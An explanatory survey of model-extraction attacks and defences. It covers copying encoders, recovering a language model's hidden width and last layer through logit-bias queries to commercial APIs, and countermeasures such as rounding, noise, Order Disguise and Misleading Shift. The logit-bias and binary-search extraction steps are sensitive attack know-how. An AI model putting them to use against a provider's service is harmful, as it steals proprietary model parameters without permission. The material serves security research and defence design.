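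Encoders don't seem to need fewer queries than classifiers, even though each answer is much longer. In another test on a CIFAR-10 encoder, the copy's accuracy rose from 58.4% with 5,000 queries to 67.5% with 20,000, which matched the target's 67.3%. On STL-10, the same copy reached only 55.3%, against 74.5% for the target, and using 50,000 queries barely helped. The label-only attack by Oliynyk and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 89.2% agreement with 5,000 queries. Its copies were pre-trained, and agreement is a different measure from accuracy, so the two attacks can't be ranked. But if the length of the answer determined how well an attack works, an attack that receives 512 numbers per query should have done much better than one that receives a single label.

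Training a copy uses little of the available information, as the ImageNet encoder shows. After 250,000 queries, the best copy reached 80.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.3% for the target. The target's answers to those queries contained 512 million numbers, while an encoder of this type has about 23.5 million weights. If every number gave an independent equation and the attacker could solve them all, about 11,500 queries would be enough to recover the weights.

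### Why word scores reveal the last layer

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary, so it is a classifier, often with tens of thousands of classes. Most of the network turns the prompt into a list of hidden values, whose length is the model's hidden width. The last layer is linear and multiplies the hidden values by a matrix with one row of weights per token, which gives one logit per token.

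Take a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of two:

| Token | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | −1 |

A prompt with hidden values (3, 1) produces the logits (3, 1, 4, 5), and one with hidden values (1, 2) produces (1, 2, 3, 0). A third prompt, with hidden values (2, −1), produces (2, −1, 1, 5), which is the first prompt's logits minus the second's.

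Every further prompt also gives a combination of the first two lists. C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, and D's is always twice A's minus B's. Each answer contains four numbers, but all the answers lie in a two-dimensional subspace, a plane through the origin, because only two hidden values produce them. An attacker who sees the logits can learn the hidden width by counting the independent answers.

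In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this to attack commercial models. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no answer is an exact combination of the others. Instead, the attacker calculates how widely the answers spread in each independent direction and looks for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. Carlini and colleagues found the width to within one for five of six open models. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, appeared to have a width of 757 instead of 768 because, they found, it effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

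The attacker can also recover most of the information in the last layer. In the example, writing the first two answers side by side as columns gives a new matrix with the rows (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 0). With hidden values of (1, 0), this matrix produces (3, 1, 4, 5), the same answer the real matrix produces with (3, 1). With suitable hidden values, the new matrix can produce every answer the real model can.

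The two matrices differ only by a two-by-two matrix that mixes the columns, and an attacker can't work out that matrix from the logits. Carlini and colleagues prove that no attack can remove this uncertainty completely for the standard language model design. LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its last layer has about 131 million weights and the unknown mixing matrix has about 17 million entries.

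### Getting the scores out of a service

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned every logit. OpenAI's service returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, to encourage or block particular words.

An attacker can use the bias to push any four tokens into the top five, next to the token that was already the likeliest. If the bias is B, then for a boosted token i and the likeliest token r,

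zᵢ − zᵣ = ln pᵢ − ln pᵣ − B,

where z is the original logit and p the probability the service returns. In the example with logits (3, 1, 4, 5), D is the likeliest token. Adding 10 to B's logit raises it to 11, so the two log-probabilities differ by 6. Subtracting the bias of 10 gives −4, the original difference between 1 and 5.

At four tokens per query, one complete answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries. The attacker needs at least as many answers as the hidden width, although a few thousand tokens per answer are enough to find the width alone. Finlayson and colleagues add that later answers take far fewer queries once the attacker knows the subspace, because measuring about 4,096 logits then determines the other 96,000, just as A and B determine C and D in the example. They estimate about 800 queries for each later answer.

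Carlini and colleagues attacked five of OpenAI's models with its permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths they recovered were correct and asked them not to publish two of them.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
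| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They extracted the last layer from only two models, using fewer than 20 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for babbage. Apart from the unknown mixing, the extracted weights were typically off by less than 0.001.

Finlayson and colleagues tested a different version of gpt-3.5-turbo and measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty answers would make the measurement too high. The first reason is weak, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two.

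### When the service returns only the chosen token

The attack can work without probabilities. If the service returns only the chosen token, the attacker can use binary search to find the smallest bias that makes the model switch to another token. That bias equals the gap between the two logits. The same search finds a point on a linear classifier's boundary, except that here the attacker moves the boundary instead of the input.

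The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the service returned five log-probabilities. Hiding the log-probabilities multiplied the queries by about 15, close to the factor of 13 or 14 for exact copies of linear and quadratic models. The label-only version was also slightly less precise, at 18 bits per logit instead of 23. It took fewer queries than simple binary search because the attacker could test many tokens at once, and each answer identified one of them.

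This method depends on the bias setting, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from a service that doesn't offer it. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the setting, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities. The last option would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or raise its cost, using defences like these. Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on the high cost of working without log-probabilities. They warned that this protection weakens once anyone has mapped the subspace, because the result can be published and reused. They would prefer that providers keep the access, since customers can use the subspace to check whether a provider has quietly changed its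 model.

### What stayed hidden

The last layer is a small part of a language model, about 2% of the weights in LLaMA 7B. An attacker who has only this layer can't generate text, because the layers that turn a prompt into hidden values are missing. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to those earlier layers.

The attacks on ReLU networks don't help either, because a prompt consists of whole tokens, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts. Language models are also far larger and contain components that those attacks can't handle.

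*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies theoretically whether an efficient algorithm could copy an entire model of a simpler kind, such as a hidden Markov model. This early type of language model moves between unseen states as it produces words.

Logits can also reveal information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits could predict, better than chance, some attributes that the query hadn't asked about. It also compared the top two logits at every layer of a model with the same number of logits from the last layer alone (66 to 82, depending on the model) and found that both contained similar information. This supports the idea that the number of values matters, although the experiment measured leakage about inputs, not weights.

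### Counting values and unknowns

In these results, whether a model does regression or classification doesn't reliably predict how well extraction works. Attackers recovered the last layer of a language model, which is a classifier, with much the same algebra that works on a linear regression. They have made only approximate copies of photo filters, which are regression models.

The number of returned values is a better guide to how easily a model can be copied when comparing different outputs from the same model. Embeddings produced better copies than the outputs of a classifier built on the same encoder, and returning five log-probabilities instead of one token cut the number of queries needed to recover each logit by a factor of 15.

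Output size is a less reliable guide to how many queries an attack needs when comparing different models. A 256-by-256 photo filter returns 384 times as many numbers as the CIFAR-10 encoder, but attackers still used thousands of queries on it. A model with a larger output usually has more to copy, and many of its output values depend on each other or on the input.

Adding a fifth token to the four-token model would lengthen every answer by one number, but it would also add two unknown weights. Once the attacker knew those weights, they could calculate the fifth logit from A and B, so it would provide no new information. Similarly, a model with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 gives at most 4,096 independent numbers per prompt. The other 95,904 logits help the attacker recover the last layer, but provide no further equations about the layers before it.

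## What rounding and noise protect in each kind of service

A provider can limit the information in an answer by shortening, rounding or distorting it, as long as customers still get what they pay for. A classification service can hide or falsify its probabilities and still deliver the label, but any change to a regression service's number also reaches honest customers.

In practice, this asymmetry gives classifiers less extra protection than it suggests, because few customers need every digit of a regression model's prediction, and a classifier that hides its probabilities still gives the attacker a label.

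### Rounding

Suppose a model's house-price estimates are typically off by $30,000. Rounding them to the nearest $10,000 adds a typical error of about $2,900, which raises the total error by less than 0.5%, so customers would hardly notice. If prices go up to $1 million and are given in whole dollars, this rounding cuts the most information an answer can carry from about 20 bits to fewer than seven. A regression service can therefore also withhold the digits beyond its own accuracy.

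Losing those digits may not stop an attacker. Suppose a service rounds the output of the earlier linear model, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5, to the nearest whole number. The input (0, 0) returns 5 and (1,000, 0) returns 3,005. Each answer is off by at most 0.5, so the attacker's estimate of the first weight is off by at most 0.001.

If the service accepts only inputs between 0 and 1, the attacker can search for the places where the rounded answer changes. With x₂ at 0, the answer changes from 5 to 6 at x₁ = 0.167 and from 6 to 7 at x₁ = 0.5. The unrounded values there must be 5.5 and 6.5, so the weight on x₁ is 1 divided by 0.333, or 3. Ten steps of binary search locate each change to within 0.001. Rounding turns the regression model into a classifier with ordered classes, but the attacker knows the value at each boundary and so can recover the model's scale.

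Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on classifiers in 2016, when BigML returned probabilities to five decimal places and Amazon to 16 significant digits. For multiclass logistic regressions, rounding to four or five decimals did not affect the equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still produced far better copies than attacks that used labels alone.

The sigmoid helps explain why two decimals are enough for a good copy. Near a probability of 0.5, rounding to two decimals changes the recovered value of f(x) by at most about 0.02. The error is much larger near 0 or 1. For example, rounding 0.993307 to 0.99 gives an f(x) of 4.6 instead of 5. An attacker can avoid most of this error by choosing inputs with probabilities near 0.5.

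Rounding worked better on classification trees because it gave more leaves the same identifier. Rounding confidence values to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the trees, but the IRS and Email Importance trees needed rounding to two decimals.

Rounding confidence values did nothing to protect the regression trees, since every leaf already had its own prediction. Tramèr and colleagues noted that a provider could round the predictions too, but that this might make the service less useful to customers than rounding confidence values would. In the earlier house-price tree, rounding to the nearest $10,000 leaves the three prices distinct, but rounding to the nearest $50,000 turns both $180,000 and $195,000 into $200,000, so an attack that starts from the 60 m² house stops early. Customers then get prices up to $20,000 away from the model's estimate.

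### Noise and averaging

A provider can also add random noise to each answer. If the noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of m independent answers to the same query has an error of about σ/√m. With a standard deviation of 1, averaging 100 answers reduces the error to about 0.1, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to about 0.01. Each extra decimal place requires 100 times as many queries. For a linear regression with 112 inputs, getting 100 answers to each of 113 queries would cost $1.13 at Amazon's old price.

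A provider can block this by storing the first noisy answer for each input and returning it whenever that input is repeated. If the true value is 20 and the first answer is 21.3, then 100 identical queries all return 21.3, and their average is still off by 1.3.

However, the attacker can average out independent noise without repeating a query, by sending 11,300 different inputs and fitting a linear model to the answers by least squares. The copy's mean squared error would be about 113/11,300, or 0.01. An honest customer who asks once gets an answer with a mean squared error of 1, which is 100 times the copy's.

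An attacker can also get around stored answers by making small changes to an input when the target changes smoothly. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes such an attack by Lukas and colleagues, which averages a classifier's predictions over several altered versions of the same input.

Adding noise during training, a common way to achieve differential privacy, protects the training records but doesn't address extraction. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores the data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting model reveals nothing about the training records, but an attacker can still recover all its weights by solving equations.

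### A defence for regression services

*Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies repeated queries against linear and logistic regressions. For a model with d features, the attack sends each of the d + 1 equation-solving queries many times and averages the answers before solving the equations.

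They tested it on three logistic regressions that used BDPL, an earlier defence based on differential privacy. Label agreement was 61% to 67% with 1,000 queries and 88% with 20,000. They also attacked three linear regressions, but those models had no noise, so the results don't show the effect of averaging. Without noise, d + 1 queries should recover a linear regression almost exactly, so the errors in the copies must have come from something else.

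Their proposed defence changes how the service generates noise. In differential privacy, a number called the privacy budget, ε, controls the amount. The standard Gaussian method uses a standard deviation of at least

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ/ε,

where Δ is the most that one training record can change the result, and δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. A smaller budget means more noise. With a constant budget, the noise always has the same distribution, which Li and colleagues identify as the weakness their attack exploits.

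The defence randomly divides incoming queries into groups of d + 1 and adds made-up queries to any group that is too small. It then chooses new budgets for each group, looking for the least noise that still distorts every weight by a required amount. Finally, it adds noise to both the input and the output.

The table shows the copies' fidelity after 20,000 queries, measured by the mean squared difference between copy and target for linear regressions and by label agreement for logistic regressions. In the comparison column, the linear regressions have no defence and the logistic regressions use BDPL.

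| Data set | Model | Comparison | New defence, ε = 5 per feature | New defence, ε = 20 per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forestfires | linear | 0.54 | 15.3 | 14.3 |
| GeoOriginal | linear | 0.013 | 16.2 | 14.9 |
| UJIIndoor | linear | 0.46 | 15.9 | 14.1 |
| Mushroom | logistic | 88% | 51% | 58% |
| Iris | logistic | 88% | 53% | 63% |
| Bank | logistic | 88% | 49% | 55% |

Honest customers apparently lost much less. In tests with budgets of up to 1 per feature, which should mean more noise, the protected linear regressions had a mean squared error of at most about 0.45. With a budget of 1, the protected logistic regressions were right about 86% of the time.

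These results probably overstate the protection. Li and colleagues scaled their data to lie between 0 and 1, so a copy that always answered 0.5 should have a squared error of at most about 0.25. The attack's error of 15 was far worse, probably because solving the equations amplified the noise. An attacker could instead train a copy on the noisy answers, which were accurate enough for customers. The logistic regressions have the same weakness, since 20,000 mostly correct labels can be good training data.

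Varying the amount of noise doesn't prevent averaging either. If 50 answers have noise with a standard deviation of 1 and another 50 have noise with a standard deviation of 2, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.16. Averaging fails when the errors are correlated or don't average to zero. Li and colleagues describe the noise in different groups as uncorrelated, so averaging repeated queries should still work against a linear regression.

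### Measuring what a defence costs

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) propose a framework called Model Privacy, which compares a defence's effect on attackers with its effect on customers. Most of its theory concerns regression. It uses two quantities:

- The utility loss is the average error that the defence adds to customers' answers. With squared error, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a utility loss of 0.25.
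- The privacy level is the expected error of the attacker's copy. It assumes that the attacker chooses the best of a given set of attacks and that the target is the hardest one in a given class to copy.

A higher privacy level is better for the provider, but a service could reach a high level by returning pure noise, which would make it useless. Wang and colleagues therefore compare defences only at the same utility loss.

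They first apply this to an attacker who uses k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the value at a new input by averaging the answers to the k closest queries. They also derive results for an attacker who can use any learning method. The table gives examples for a target with two inputs and a limited slope, after n = 10,000 queries. Each defence has a utility loss U of 0.25. The formulas omit constant factors, so the values are only rough.

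| Defence | Copy's squared error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/n | 0.0001 |
| Independent noise | √(U/n) | 0.005 |
| Noise with long-lasting correlation, γ = 0.2 | √(U/n) + U/n^γ | 0.045 |
| The same constant added to every answer (k-nearest neighbours only) | U | 0.25 |

Independent noise mostly disappears when the attacker averages neighbouring answers. Correlated noise lasts longer because neighbouring answers tend to be wrong in the same direction. In this example, the correlation between two answers separated by k others falls slowly, in proportion to k^−0.2. Averaging 100 times as many answers divides the standard deviation of the average by 10 for independent noise, but by only about 1.6 for this correlated noise.

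Adding a constant works best because averaging does not remove it. Wang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, no defence with the same utility loss does better against an attacker who uses k-nearest neighbours. A provider who wants this attacker's copy to be wrong by a certain amount must make its own answers wrong by about as much.

A constant added to every prediction is easy to remove if the attacker has some true values. Suppose a service adds $10,000 to every house price and actual sales vary around the model's estimates by $30,000. An attacker could estimate the shift to within about $3,000 by comparing 100 sales with the service's answers. A constant can also harm customers more than the measured utility loss would imply, because it doesn't cancel when they add up many predictions.

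### Noise that looks like part of the model

A provider that knows how the attacker will build the copy can do more damage to it. Wang and colleagues show this for polynomial regression, where the attacker fits curves of different degrees and chooses among them with a statistical criterion. If the target is quadratic and the service adds no noise, the attacker recovers it exactly with a few queries.

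The Order Disguise defence adds an error that is a polynomial of a higher degree. The attacker's criterion then selects the higher degree, so the copy includes the false terms. This can hurt the copy more than the customers when most inputs are small. For example, adding 3x³ changes the answer by only 0.08 at x = 0.3 but by 2.2 at x = 0.9. If a batch of queries contains no inputs near 0.9, its answers are only slightly wrong, but the copy will be badly wrong on inputs near 0.9.

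In theory, the copy's error can grow arbitrarily large relative to the utility loss U as the number of queries n increases. With independent noise, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to U/n, and with a constant it stays near U.

Wang and colleagues also simulated this with the target (2x − 1)², using 20 to 500 queries and a utility loss of 0.25. Without a defence, 20 queries were enough for an essentially perfect copy. Independent noise helped little, and correlated noise helped somewhat more. Order Disguise was the only defence that made the copy's error larger than the utility loss.

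A similar defence for linear regression misleads attackers who try to work out which features matter. In one simulation, the target had 40 features, 15 of which affected the output, and the attacker had 50 queries. The defence shifted the answers towards values that only some of the relevant features could explain. The attacker selected more wrong features than under any other defence tested, and the copy predicted worse.

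The framework also covers kernel ridge regression and neural networks, and includes a defence designed for attackers who use kernel ridge regression. Across these methods, Wang and colleagues conclude that independent noise offers little protection and that effective noise has to depend on the queries and on the attacker's method. Learning methods separate a pattern from random scatter, so an attacker can remove independent noise by collecting more data. But the copy reproduces noise that changes smoothly with the input, because that noise looks like part of the pattern.

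Tailored noise is harder to use in practice than in these simulations. Order Disguise calculates its changes from the whole batch of queries, but many services have to answer each query immediately. Its protection also depends on the attacker's method. An attacker who already knew that the target was quadratic could fit only a quadratic and avoid the false higher terms, although some of the added error would remain in the fit.

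In their survey, Zhao and colleagues describe another approach, which is to alter answers only when a query looks suspicious. This could spare most customers of a regression service from altered answers too. But the provider must tell an attacker's queries from a customer's, which is difficult if the attacker sends realistic inputs.

### False probabilities with the right label

Classification services can use defences that never change the label. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes one that changes the probabilities as much as possible while keeping the top class the same. *Fusion* (2022) uses Reverse Sigmoid, which alters only the network's final layer of probabilities and preserves the model's accuracy.

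*QUEEN* (2024) includes an algorithm that changes the network's internal description of an input in small steps. It stops just before the label would change and returns the probabilities from that point, so customers who need only the label are unaffected. For a picture that the model confidently classifies as a cat, it might return a probability for "cat" that is barely the highest, along with misleading probabilities for the other classes.

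A regression service has no equivalent to these defences, but their protection is limited. An attacker can discard the false probabilities and train on the labels, so a defence that keeps every label correct can't make copying harder than it would be if the service returned only labels. Compared with using unaltered probabilities, using only labels takes about 13 times as many queries for exact copies of linear models, and about three times as many for one of the image attacks above.

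Wang and colleagues tested several defences on a hate speech detector that returns the probability that a sentence is toxic. The attacker therefore gets one number per query, as with a scalar regression. Without a defence, 1,000 queries produced a copy with about 90% of the original's performance. At one cent each, the queries would cost $10, while having people label the original training data at the same price would cost over $1,000.

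One defence, Deceptive Perturbation, makes confident probabilities less confident without changing the label, but it hardly hindered the attack. Randomly shuffling some of the probabilities didn't help much either.

Wang and colleagues' own defence, Misleading Shift, did much better. It raises the probability of whichever class is most common among the attacker's queries. The copies then put nearly every sentence in that class, and their F1 score fell close to zero. A model's F1 score is low when it misses most toxic sentences or labels many harmless ones as toxic.

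This defence can change the label. If most queries are normal sentences, a shift of 2 in the logit lowers a toxic probability of 0.60 to 0.17, so the service calls the sentence normal. But the shift doesn't change how the sentences rank by probability. An attacker whose copy learned the shifted probabilities could recover the original labels by flagging everything above 0.12 instead of 0.50. The near-zero F1 score may therefore overstate the protection, although the attacker would need some correctly labelled sentences to find that threshold.

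### Selling a decision instead of a number

Some regression services could hide their predictions by returning only a decision based on them. Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026) study such services in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*. In one of their examples, the service predicts how likely a user is to click on each of five types of video, then returns only a recommendation of which types to show.

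A service that hides its numeric predictions can still reveal its model through its recommendations. If the options compete for limited space, the recommendations reveal how the predictions compare. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that an attacker can then recover a linear prediction model, apart from its overall scale. If the service instead makes a separate yes/no choice for each type, the attacker learns only the sign of each prediction, not their relative sizes.

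The defence changes the recommendation only when two or more options are nearly tied, so customers lose little. If the best option has a predicted click rate of 10.0% and the next has 9.9%, swapping them lowers the predicted click rate by 0.1 percentage points. The service stores its choice for each set of nearly tied options and repeats it for every input that produces the same set. An attacker who asks again, or asks about a slightly different user, therefore often gets the same altered answer.

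In simulations by Elmachtoub and colleagues, this defence protected the model better than adding Gaussian noise to the predictions. After 3,000 queries, the copies were less accurate than without the defence, although they were still improving. They did not study attackers who take the defence into account, leaving that for future work. The defence also relies on near-ties between decisions, where giving the customer a slightly worse decision can mislead the attacker. A service that returns its predictions as numbers has no such ties.
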